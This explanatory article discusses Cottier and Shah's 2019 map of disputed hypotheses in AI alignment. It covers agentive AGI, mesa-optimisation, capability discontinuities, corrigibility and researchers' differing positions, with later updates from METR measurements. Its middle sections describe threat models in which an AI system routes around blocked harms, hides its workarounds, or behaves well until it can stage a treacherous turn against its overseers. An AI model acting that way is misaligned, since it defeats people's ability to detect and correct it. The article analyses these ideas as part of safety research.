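# Cottier and Shah's 2019 map of key hypotheses in AI alignment

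## Why was the map made?

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* is a post that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published on 15 August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. It consists of a diagram, called a hypothesis map, and a written commentary. The diagram's boxes hold disputed claims about advanced AI, failure scenarios and research approaches, and its arrows show which of these favour or disfavour each other. The commentary covers fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question, and lists further reading. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the post twelve days later in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). Cottier seems to have led the work, since the acknowledgements thank Shah for feedback and assistance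 throughout.

Cottier and Shah use *alignment* to mean getting an AI system either to reliably do what an overseer intends or to try to do so, depending on the part of the diagram. A system that tries to help but fails through incompetence is aligned only in the second, weaker sense. They define *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, whether or not it pursues goals of its own. People in AI safety usually used the term more narrowly, for a single agent pursuing its goal without bounds, which the post calls *agentive AGI*. The map can therefore include the question of whether the first AGI will be agentive, which many earlier writers had answered in their definition of AGI.

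### What a crux is

Cottier and Shah were looking for the cruxes of the debate. A crux is a question where a different answer would change a person's conclusion. The *Double Crux* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other believes there are none. Either would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so they can stop arguing about safety and check for crocodiles.

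This use of the word comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR originated a technique called double crux, and Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, explained it to the public in *Double Crux – A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement*. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a further claim B that they also disagree about, such that both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". In a later chapter for CFAR's handbook, Sabien, in *Double Crux*, treats agreement on those if-then statements as the goal, even where the two people never settle B itself. (The chapter also points out that "crux" and "crucial" share a root.)

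Few beliefs rest on a single support. In Sabien's essay, a person may have about eight co-cruxes, any five of which would be enough. Views about AI risk also tend to have many partial supports that affect each other, so there is good reason to write them down.

### The debate in early 2019

Most of the early published arguments that an AI accident could end civilisation came from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the usual scenario, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other system and any human. Researchers give it a simple goal, but it pursues that goal in ways they never intended, and nobody can stop it.

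In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Ben Garfinkel found that the published arguments were not decisive. Garfinkel complained partly that there was so little material: a book, some essays and almost no detailed criticism, most of it older than the recent rise of deep learning. The scenario in those arguments also reverses the usual order of machine learning, in which developers first choose a goal or a form of feedback and the system then becomes capable under it. Garfinkel still thought AI was possibly the most promising area to work in, but warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, a possible sign of motivated reasoning. Asked for an example, Garfinkel described a personal shift of concern from accidents towards war and instability.

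One reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, agreed that the case needed clarifying. Its writer claimed to have a very good mental map of how arguments about AI risk can go and what objections they meet, and thought it would be good to have that map in some other form.

Richard Ngo came back from a conference in January 2019 struck by how much the participants' reasons differed. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, separated six arguments:

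- **Maximisers.** A superintelligent system will behave as if it maximises some function. Nobody can write down a function that captures human values, and the system will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it.
- **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they do not know how to build an agent that actually tries to do it.
- **Prosaic alignment.** AI systems built without any breakthrough in understanding come to dominate the economy, because firms and states that slow down for safety lose to those that do not. Their decisions eventually become too complex for humans to correct.
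- **Human safety.** No human would reliably produce a good long-term future if given absolute power, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values is not enough.
- **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** AI that does what it is told can still help people to invent weapons or to make a dictatorship permanent.
- **Large impacts.** AI will probably change the world so much that ways of steering it deserve study, even under great uncertainty about the details.

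A person can accept any one of these six arguments and reject the other five, although Ngo admits that they overlap and that the division is subjective. Ngo saw new reasons for an old conclusion as a warning sign, much as Garfinkel had. But Ngo also argued that someone in the 1930s could have been right to worry about nuclear weapons while being unsure whether the danger was deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political upheaval. Ngo concluded that the field was "still confused about the very problem we are facing", and proposed more explanatory writing and research agendas that specify the problem they address and the assumptions they need.

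In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published on 25 May 2019, Tom Adamczewski of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found that Bostrom's conclusion depends on a *discontinuity*, a sudden, explosive jump in AI capabilities that leaves little time to correct mistakes. Without this jump, it is harder to see how one system could gain a decisive lead over all others, or why people could not learn from trial and error. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped the assumption but still worried about alignment, while other writers had shifted their focus to misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values through competition. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one. Adamczewski also found it unclear which argument motivated which people, and asked them to say, because the answer affects what safety work should come first.

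A commenter on Adamczewski's piece suggested that the field had gained new people rather than changed its members' minds. In this view, people who worried mainly about misuse had existed all along but had only recently joined the field. Cottier and Shah note that support for a discontinuity had apparently fallen a good deal within a few years, and they leave open whether beliefs had changed or new people had arrived. The suspicion of motivated reasoning is therefore weaker than it first looks, since the arguments common in a community can change without any member changing theirs.

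### The gap that the authors named

Cottier and Shah wrote that they largely shared the assessments in recent talks and posts of this kind, but they still found a lack of analysis of "the reasons to favour one argument over another", by which they meant the hypotheses or cruxes underneath the arguments. Garfinkel and Ngo both gave feedback on drafts, and the recommended reading includes Adamczewski's essay.

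Ngo's list illustrates what Cottier and Shah had in mind. The maximiser argument and the prosaic argument both end with humans losing control of the future. In the first, this happens because a single system outpaces everyone, and in the second, because control slips away through a long series of ordinary economic decisions. Choosing between them requires a view on whether capabilities will jump and whether advanced AI will take the form of one goal-directed agent. The list mentions such questions in passing, inside the arguments. Cottier and Shah made them the boxes of a diagram and attached the arguments to them.

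### Three recent works behind the map

Much of the material was only months old. Three works published in 2019 appear in the recommended reading for eight of the fifteen hypotheses.

Eric Drexler's book-length report from January, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), made the largest contribution, to five of the eight. Drexler objects that people studying superintelligence had nearly always pictured a mind with goals. He starts instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it, and AI technology then improves itself without any single system rewriting its own code. This leads to *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), a broad collection of task-specific services that includes the service of developing new ones. Language translation is one of Drexler's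 examples of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the comprehensiveness of the services plays the role that generality plays in AGI.

If Drexler is right, agents are one kind of product among many, and the maximiser argument is much weaker. Advanced AI could still be dangerous, and the report has a chapter on how AI services could empower bad actors or make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent. Shah knew the argument well and had published a summary of it on 8 January. The entry on CAIS at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes this summary as very clear. The report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler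 judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged from anything he had anticipated in the report.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, supplied the idea of *mesa-optimisation*. Training is an optimisation process that searches over possible models. According to the summary of the paper in the online notes *The alignment problem*, some of those models may be optimisers themselves, with an internal objective that differs from the training objective. Cottier and Shah illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection optimised for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who optimise for other things, such as pleasure, even where these conflict with fitness. The idea matters to the dispute with Drexler because it describes how agents could arise without anyone setting out to build them.

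The remaining work is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a post of 17 March. It tells a two-part story in place of the one in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everybody else. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and a slow catastrophe follows as measurable goals crowd out the rest. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate the system and cause a sudden breakdown. The post gave the map a route to disaster that begins gradually, which somebody might worry about even if they don't expect a discontinuity in AI progress.

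### What the authors put in and left out

Cottier and Shah focused on areas where they thought others had done less to identify the key hypotheses. They list rational agency and goal-directedness, CAIS, the case for foundational over practical research, and *corrigibility*. They define a corrigible AI system as one that tries to help its overseer, acts to improve its model of what the overseer wants, and has an incentive to make sure that any subsystems it creates are aligned. The hope is that such a system would tend to correct small errors in its own alignment. They concede that the definition is still vague.

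Cottier and Shah give two criteria for including an idea, which they worked out "in hindsight". The idea had to be closely connected to the problem of artificial systems optimising adversarially against humans, and somebody had to have explained it well enough for Cottier and Shah to believe it plausible. The first criterion keeps the map close to technical safety research and leaves out people who misuse an obedient AI, an omission one reader later pointed out in a comment. The second makes the selection depend on what the two of them had read and found convincing.

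They also left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial within the AI safety community. The post names four as examples and does not explain them:

- **Orthogonality:** any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals.
- **Complexity of value:** human values are too intricate for anyone to write down precisely.
- **Goodhart's Curse:** a system that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of value tends to find the cases where the measure and the value come apart.
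- **A catastrophe-sensitive setting:** people will use AI where a failure could be catastrophic.

People who accept the premises that the map assumes can still disagree about what follows from them. Drexler accepts orthogonality but uses it to challenge the standard argument. He argues that if intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve narrow and bounded ones, which give a system less reason to seize resources. Garfinkel grants that human preferences are nuanced, but observes that machine learning already produces behaviour that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter.

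Cottier and Shah say that the map does not include every key hypothesis in AI alignment or every reason for or against the ideas it covers, but they expected it to reduce confusion. One of them later told a reader that they had not designed it to guide what people should work on, though it could serve that purpose, and described it as a starting point and an example for future work.

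## Which hypotheses does the map link, and what research does each support?

### How to read the diagram

According to *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a reading list for people who want to map the field, the diagram links hypotheses, scenarios, research agendas and catastrophic problems. One of the problems is "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence". Each hypothesis is in a blue box titled with a question, such as "Agentive AGI?", and the title leads to a heading in the written commentary.

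Some arrows are labelled Yes, No or Defer. Readers follow Yes if they accept a hypothesis, No if they reject it, and Defer if they think it is too early to answer. Cottier and Shah warn readers not to blindly follow an arrow that has a reason beside it, since they may disagree with the reason.

An arrow in the map represents soft evidence, not logical implication. For example, someone who expects the first AGI to be an agent has some reason to want proof of its safety, but may decide that other considerations matter more. A missing arrow doesn't mean there is no connection, because one author told a reader that a connection had to be strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

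Four research approaches recur in the commentary:

- **(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment** aims at a guarantee close to a mathematical proof.
- **Foundational or "deconfusion" research** tries to clear up basic concepts, such as agency, that nobody yet understands well.
- **Work on current machine learning** looks for safety methods that suit today's techniques and might scale with them.
- **Using feedback loops to correct course** means watching for failures and fixing them as they appear.

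### Agents or services?

The largest group of hypotheses concerns the form that advanced AI will take. The central one, *Agentive AGI?*, is whether the first AGI will be most effectively modelled as a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent. Cottier and Shah admit that nobody has formalised "goal-directed", but they use it for behaviour that carries over to new circumstances and acquires power and resources. Those who answer yes can point to classical AI theory and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions and treats it as an agent. Those who answer no say that engineers have historically built things differently and that AI is taking another shape. Others want to defer the question because they think the concept of agency is too vague or fits badly with an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

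Three further hypotheses bear on whether people will build such an agent deliberately.

*Incentive for agentive AGI?* is the question of whether agents offer a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems. Agents might be more efficient or easier for humans to think about, and some people may want to build something human-like. But someone who accepts that agents are more efficient might still think they are too risky or too difficult to build, and prefer to settle for comprehensive AI services.

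*Modularity over integration?* is about whether a collection of separate AI systems would be more competent than one integrated system that uses the same resources. Separate systems gain from specialisation, but they have to share information and rely on one another's work, which adds overhead. The human economy seems to be evidence for modularity, since people specialise even though they can learn almost anything, but Cottier and Shah note that limited brain size may fully explain this. The evidence for integration includes the success of end-to-end learning, in which one system learns a whole task, and the human mind, which looks more integrated than modular.

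*Current AI R&D extrapolates to AI services?* starts from the observation that AI systems in 2019 lacked broad capabilities, did not pursue long-term goals across domains, and were not persistent and unitary. Drexler's picture requires that this remain true as AI research becomes more automated and the services become superintelligent.

Agents might also appear without anyone planning them. *Incidental agentive AGI?* covers this possibility, and one of the authors confirmed that an arrow runs from it to a box called "Target loading fails", which is named after the second of Ngo's six arguments. *Convergent rationality?* is the question of whether any sufficiently capable system ends up as a rational agent that chooses actions by their consequences. David Krueger had only recently named this idea, but Cottier and Shah thought many people already assumed it. They found some confusion about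 whether the convergence is a theoretical property, a human way of describing systems, or just the incentive to build agents under another name. *Mesa-optimisation?* covers one way agents could appear, in which a process such as training produces a powerful optimiser.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists similar reasons for expecting goal-directed AI: such AI is likely to be valuable, and training may produce it unintentionally. Grace also cites "coherence arguments", which are close to convergent rationality. The two routes were therefore still part of the standard case three years after the map, even as presented in a critique of it.

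Since then, AI models have become able to work alone for long stretches. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR gave models a wide range of work, including designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Breadth was one of the qualities AI models lacked in 2019, and it is hard to say they still lack it. This weakens the extrapolation to narrow services and gives some support to integration.

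It gives much less support to *Agentive AGI?* itself. A system that spends a day on a task somebody sets and then stops has a bounded goal, and Drexler could call it a service. A time horizon measures how much a system can do, which is little evidence of whether its goals have any limit. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that capability and goals are more closely connected, because novel scientific projects that would take many people several years require robust goal-directed behaviour. METR's figure of about a day cannot confirm this, because a system might manage a day's work without such behaviour.

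*Mesa-optimisation?* is the hypothesis that a trained model internally searches among options for the one that best serves an objective. If training unintentionally taught a model to please whoever scores it, that would not settle the hypothesis, because the model could do this through learned habits, without any such search. A mesa-optimiser could also pursue something unrelated to its score.

### How fast will capabilities grow?

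Cottier and Shah split discontinuity, which most writers before 2019 had treated as a single event, into two hypotheses. They credit Garfinkel with pointing out why the distinction can matter. *Discontinuity to AGI?* is about explosive growth that leads to the first agentive AGI. They thought this would most likely come from a new algorithm, a change of architecture or a large increase in resources. *Discontinuity from AGI?* is about explosive growth afterwards, most likely because the system can improve itself.

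*Recursive self improvement?* is about which of two ways of automating AI research is more likely. In one, a single AI system improves by doing AI research and modifying itself. In the other, automation spreads across many systems and teams, as Drexler expects.

Developments in 2025 partly tested the idea that more resources could cause a jump. Developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4. ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this brought no very large jumps. Progress did speed up, however. METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

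Growth this fast can still be continuous, and a jump would be hard to identify in the data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an apparent jump. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released only two and a half months after it, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the increase could have been almost nothing or enormous.

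*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, points to the same weakness. It added the uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Finding a discontinuity requires precise horizon estimates, because one has to show that a particular model is far above the trend.

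Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, has a more basic objection. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. METR's numbers can show that models complete longer tasks, but doubling the time horizon need not mean doubling capability. Forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a related problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they could not say what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

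The evidence on automated research is more dramatic and harder to check. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

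METR's estimate led forecasters to change their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's estimate, even the author who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

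If METR is right, AI is now speeding up the development of AI, which many people would call recursive self-improvement. It is less clear that this supports the map's hypothesis about recursive self-improvement. People and AI systems at Anthropic share the research, which resembles Drexler's gradual automation at least as much as a single system rewriting itself. An automated researcher of the kind Lifland and colleagues expect would be harder to classify, because a company might run thousands of copies of one model and the hypothesis does not specify whether they count as one system or many. Cottier and Shah also associated recursive improvement mainly with the period after AGI, but the feedback has already begun.

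### Which methods will work?

*ML scales to AGI?* is the question of whether contemporary machine learning can reach general human level and beyond without fundamental changes in its assumptions or methods. Cottier and Shah accept that people could argue about how much change counts as fundamental, but they care more about the practical consequence of whether safety work on today's systems will apply to the systems where the stakes are highest.

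The evidence since 2019 favours the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning, one of the methods it names, has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where success depends on judgment. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The hypothesis remains open on tasks like these, because AGI in Cottier and Shah's sense covers far more than coding and mathematics.

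Some people still expect a different method to replace language models. *Foom & Doom 2*, for example, forecasts a shift to "brain-like AGI". Current methods might also produce an AI that can do research, and that AI may invent the next paradigm. Safety work on language models could then lose its relevance, even though machine learning had scaled a very long way.

*Deep insights needed?* concerns whether we need a much deeper understanding of intelligence to build an aligned AI. Cottier and Shah don't comment on it, but they recommend one reading, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. A later essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also makes an engineering comparison. Its writer estimates in person-years that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe but probably less hard than the Apollo programme, and that the field has done perhaps 10% to 20% of the work. The comparison is useful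 for judging how many people the field needs, but it is weaker evidence on the hypothesis, because a problem can take a great deal of effort without requiring a new theory, or require one without taking much effort.

The behaviour of current models has not settled the matter either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still defends the view in its title. Someone might hold both views because, as *Foom & Doom 2* argues, many of the reasons for feeling good about today's language models have been getting less applicable as the models change.

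*Broad basin for corrigibility?* concerns whether corrigible AI would recover from small faults in its own alignment, as a ball in a wide bowl rolls back to the bottom after a light push. Only a large fault would carry it out of the basin. Cottier and Shah report a dispute about how much theory this requires, with positions ranging from running experiments with rapid feedback and fixing errors along the way to first developing a new mathematical theory of preferences.

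Good behaviour in current models is weak evidence for a broad basin, because it shows where a model is after training, while the hypothesis concerns where the model would go after something pushed it off course. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is fairly optimistic about the difficulty of alignment but still expresses discomfort with letting AGI align itself unsupervised.

### How might failure look?

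*Inconspicuous failure?* is the question of whether a concrete, catastrophic AI failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Cottier and Shah associate the idea most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They give several reasons to expect such failures from a goal-directed system. If its designers block one harmful way of reaching its goal, it may take the nearest way they forgot to block. It may also have an incentive to behave well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, which is known as a treacherous turn. In machine learning terms, the difficulty is keeping a system reliable in circumstances unlike its training.

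*Creeping failure?* concerns whether small faults that people could notice would accumulate into a catastrophe as AI slowly gains influence. A gradual process leaves time to recognise a fault and think about solutions. But at each step the economic benefit of using more AI may outweigh the faults, so people may come to rely on a complex system that can collapse suddenly or drift away from their values. Someone who expects no discontinuity therefore still has to explain why people would act on the warnings they receive.

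### From answers to research

One path runs from *Agentive AGI?* through *Inconspicuous failure?* to near proof-level assurance. If the first AGI is an unbounded, goal-directed agent, perhaps because agents are more efficient, it has reason to work around its safeguards and hide that it is doing so. Someone who expects such an agent therefore has grounds to expect a failure that nobody sees coming, and Cottier and Shah think this second hypothesis depends significantly on the first. If nobody can see the failure coming, testing a system and repairing its faults will not be enough, since the first serious fault could leave no chance for repair. Developers would then need to be almost certain that the system is aligned before relying on it.

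The person can leave this path at either step. Someone might expect agents but believe that their failures would give clear warning, or might accept that failures would be hidden and doubt that anyone could produce the proof. Other answers lead to other approaches:

| Research approach | Answers that favour it |
|---|---|
| (Near) proof-level assurance | The first AGI is agentive; failure is inconspicuous; corrigibility has no broad basin |
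| Foundational or "deconfusion" research | Machine learning does not scale to AGI, or it is too uncertain to rely on; alignment needs deep insights |
| Work on current machine learning | Machine learning scales to AGI |
| Using feedback loops to correct course | The first AGI is not agentive; people can notice failures; there is no discontinuity |

A person who is sure that machine learning will scale may still choose foundational research, on the grounds that scaling can produce a powerful system without producing the understanding needed to align it. Conversely, some people work on current machine learning while conceding that much of their work could prove irrelevant, because they think the chance that it will matter is worth taking. Cottier and Shah also point out a loop in this part of the map. Finding a feasible way to build safe AGI from current techniques would add to the evidence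 that those techniques scale.

Correcting course through feedback requires ample opportunity for trial and error, so a discontinuity would make it less likely to work. Fast continuous growth can also be a problem. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and a developer takes six months to find and fix a fault, the newest models will by then have about three times the time horizon of the model that showed the fault.

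## How can the map show where two people disagree, and what does it miss?

Cottier and Shah hoped that the map would help researchers to identify their disagreements, but the post has no instructions for using it that way. The following procedure is a reconstruction from the map's conventions:

1. Two people separately answer every hypothesis with yes, no or defer.
2. They compare answers and mark each box where they differ.
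3. They follow the arrows from the marked boxes to the research approaches.
4. At each marked box, both ask themselves whether the opposite answer would lead them to favour different research.

A box that passes the last test for both people is a crux for their choice of research, and they can set their other differences aside. If one hypothesis depends on another, they should discuss the underlying hypothesis first. For example, two people who disagree about whether the first AGI will be an agent should discuss that before they argue about *Inconspicuous failure?*.

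### Three positions from August 2019

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, interviewed Shah nine days before the map came out and Christiano two days before. Both explained why they were more optimistic than MIRI, whose position the post also describes briefly. Neither was answering the map's questions, so placing them on it takes some interpretation. The account of MIRI comes from people who disagree with it, and Shah admitted he had no clear picture of why MIRI expected a fast takeoff.

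In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by optimising adversarially against humans, even if the people now working to protect the long-term future did nothing further. He was imagining that the AI safety field vanished but its past work and conscientious AI researchers remained. The estimate excludes other existential risks, and he gave it before adjusting for other researchers' beliefs.

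In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that the future is 10% worse in expectation because people may fail to align AI. He said he had made the number up, and it covers only AI that isn't even trying to do what its developers want. Shah's remaining 10% is a probability of extinction and Christiano's 10% is an expected loss of value, so the match between them is no evidence that they agree. Their answers to the map's questions are more informative. (A dash means no clear answer.)

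| Hypothesis | Shah | Christiano | MIRI, as others describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentive AGI?* | Doubtful | – | Yes |
| *Mesa-optimisation?* | Probably, if current methods lead to AGI soon | – | – |
| *Discontinuity to AGI?* and *from AGI?* | No | No | Yes |
| *ML scales to AGI?* | Plausible | Likely enough to work on | – |
| *Deep insights needed?* | Doubts that a precise theory of intelligence exists | Doubtful | Yes |
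| *Broad basin for corrigibility?* | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| *Inconspicuous failure?* | No | Expects evidence as AI improves | Yes |

Shah and MIRI give different answers in several of the map's boxes, and the arrows lead from those answers to different research. MIRI's answers support seeking near proof-level assurance, while Shah's support correcting course through feedback. Shah thought that proving an AI system beneficial was "basically impossible".

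Shah said that gradual takeoff was a crux for him. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, although he trusted this number even less than his others. This makes gradual takeoff a crux for how dangerous he thinks AI is, but it is less clear whether it is also a crux for his research. An interviewer asked him whether a different belief, about how much evolution built into the human brain, was a crux for his research. That belief affects when he expects AGI, but he replied that he would have to think about the question for longer than two minutes. The fourth step of the procedure may therefore be the hardest, since people can know which beliefs would change their forecasts and still be unsure whether those beliefs would change their work.

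On *Inconspicuous failure?*, the comparison narrows the disagreement to whether an AI would attempt deception before it could succeed. Shah thought that AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, which is close to MIRI's concern about a treacherous turn. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI in some earlier, less harmful deception. He said he had not tried to work out why other people expected no early warning.

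One dispute between Christiano and MIRI belongs mostly under *Broad basin for corrigibility?*. Christiano imagines breeding a docile, friendly animal that is modestly smarter than humans, and thinks this might well work. By his account, MIRI replies that the animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation. Christiano doesn't see why it would need to stay friendly through such changes, because it could help to breed a slightly smarter friendly successor.

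This difference probably passes the fourth test, at least on Christiano's side. His research agenda, iterated amplification, starts with a weak AI system that people trust. Many copies of it work together on problems that one copy could not solve. Developers then train a faster system to reproduce the result, and the cycle repeats. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Chi, 2020), Christiano is quite pessimistic about the agenda if corrigibility turns out to be impossible or extremely difficult.

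The procedure marks only the boxes where two people's answers differ, so it can miss disagreements between people who give the same answer. Shah put the chance that AGI would be a mesa-optimiser at about 70% if something like current techniques produced it within two decades. Hubinger and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation as a danger, and Shah accepted their reasons for concern. But he expected such a system to be a jumble of heuristics with no clean division between its goal and its intelligence, much like a human being, and this lowered his confidence in the classic arguments for AI risk. Someone who found mesa-optimisation alarming could give the same answer as Shah without discovering that they disagreed.

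The procedure also does little to distinguish Shah from Christiano, because they give no clearly opposed answers. Yet Christiano was developing iterated amplification, while much of Shah's research was meant to get AI researchers thinking about systems that work with humans. The map's research approaches are too broad to explain such a difference.

Finding the box where two people disagree may not help them agree either. Shah disagreed with MIRI about whether there is a precise theory of intelligence that somebody could write down as an algorithm, and predicted that conversations would not help much. In March 2020, a LessWrong user posted the question *What are some exercises for building/generating intuitions about key disagreements in AI alignment?* The user had read many of the debates between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others and no longer felt they were helping. The user suspected that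 Yudkowsky and Christiano had reached different opinions through innate intuitions and life experience, and asked for textbooks and historical examples that might pass on some of that experience.

### Will AI developers be careful?

The map has no box for part of Shah's main reason for optimism. AI Impacts lists his reasons in order of weight, and the first is that AI will develop gradually enough for people to correct it, and that AI researchers will correct safety problems instead of hacking around them and redeploying the system. The map covers gradual development in its hypotheses about discontinuity. It leaves out the claim about researchers, although Shah told the interviewers that he expected several people to disagree with it.

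A commenter on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* noticed the gap and quoted the interview's summary as evidence. The commenter had the impression that many people at MIRI expect developers to patch problems in ways that don't address the risk. The commenter argued that technical facts determine how easily people could correct course in theory, while non-technical facts determine how far anyone can rely on them to do it. Cottier agreed that this "seems like a real crux" and that including it would improve the map.

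Shah argued that developers will be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter answered that an institution bears only part of the harm of extinction, because most of the people who would die or never be born are outside it. Both points can be true, since developers who fear for their own lives have a strong reason for caution but may still accept a risk far too high for everyone else, particularly if they keep most of the profits.

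In his interview, Christiano disagrees with MIRI on the same question. He is hopeful partly because he thinks people will probably not build AI that they can see would destroy everything they value. He reports that MIRI thinks doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all, and that a large organisation in the middle of a chaotic project will struggle with the extra steps that safety requires. Both Shah and Christiano named evidence that could change their minds. Shah would look at how people handled new technologies in the past and how AI researchers deal with problems now, and Christiano would look at how well institutions solve comparable problems.

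The disagreement can be very large. *AGI Predictions*, a collection of forecasting questions posted on LessWrong in November 2020, asked readers for the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, with and without further work by the alignment community. Daniel Kokotajlo answered 53% with that work and 93% without it, which leaves a 7% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the second case. Shah put the chance of avoiding it in a similar situation at 90%. The two questions differ, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, but that explains little of the gap. Kokotajlo explained that without the community, fewer people would work on the problem, and they would be less capable and less committed. Another commenter objected that developers have to put some effort into alignment anyway, because a system that doesn't do what they intend is not much use.

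### Who has used it?

More than thirty later posts and comments link to the map, but a link may be only a recommendation. MIRI listed the map without comment in its September 2019 newsletter, which shows that somebody at MIRI knew of the map but not that MIRI accepted the position the map assigns to it.

*AGI Predictions* adapted its definition of AGI from the post. It also asked whether there would be an arms race before AGI and whether most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030, two questions that the map lacks.

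Chi quotes the written comment on corrigibility at length and does not use the diagram. Chi then restates the critics' case as an argument with three assumptions: people understand corrigibility too poorly to make it work, making it work requires a clear and formal understanding, and nobody is likely to reach that understanding. The critics conclude that nobody can rely on corrigibility. Cottier and Shah reported the view that a new mathematical theory might be necessary, but they did not say it was out of reach. Chi therefore added the third assumption. The conclusion doesn't follow without it, and stating it gives readers a definite claim to dispute.

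A February 2021 overview of the field on the Alignment Forum calls the map helpful for separating the assumptions that different groups make. It cites the map for the point that the first AGI may not be an agent, and argues that a definition of alignment should therefore cover systems that are not agents. The overview adapts its own diagram, however, from Christiano's tree of research problems.

In April 2020, Gyrodiot included the map in *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a collection of material for making a new, more practical map. Gyrodiot had read about alignment for years and found little actual advice. Gyrodiot also found that in most research agendas, researchers explained why their problems were tractable but not why those problems mattered more than another group's.

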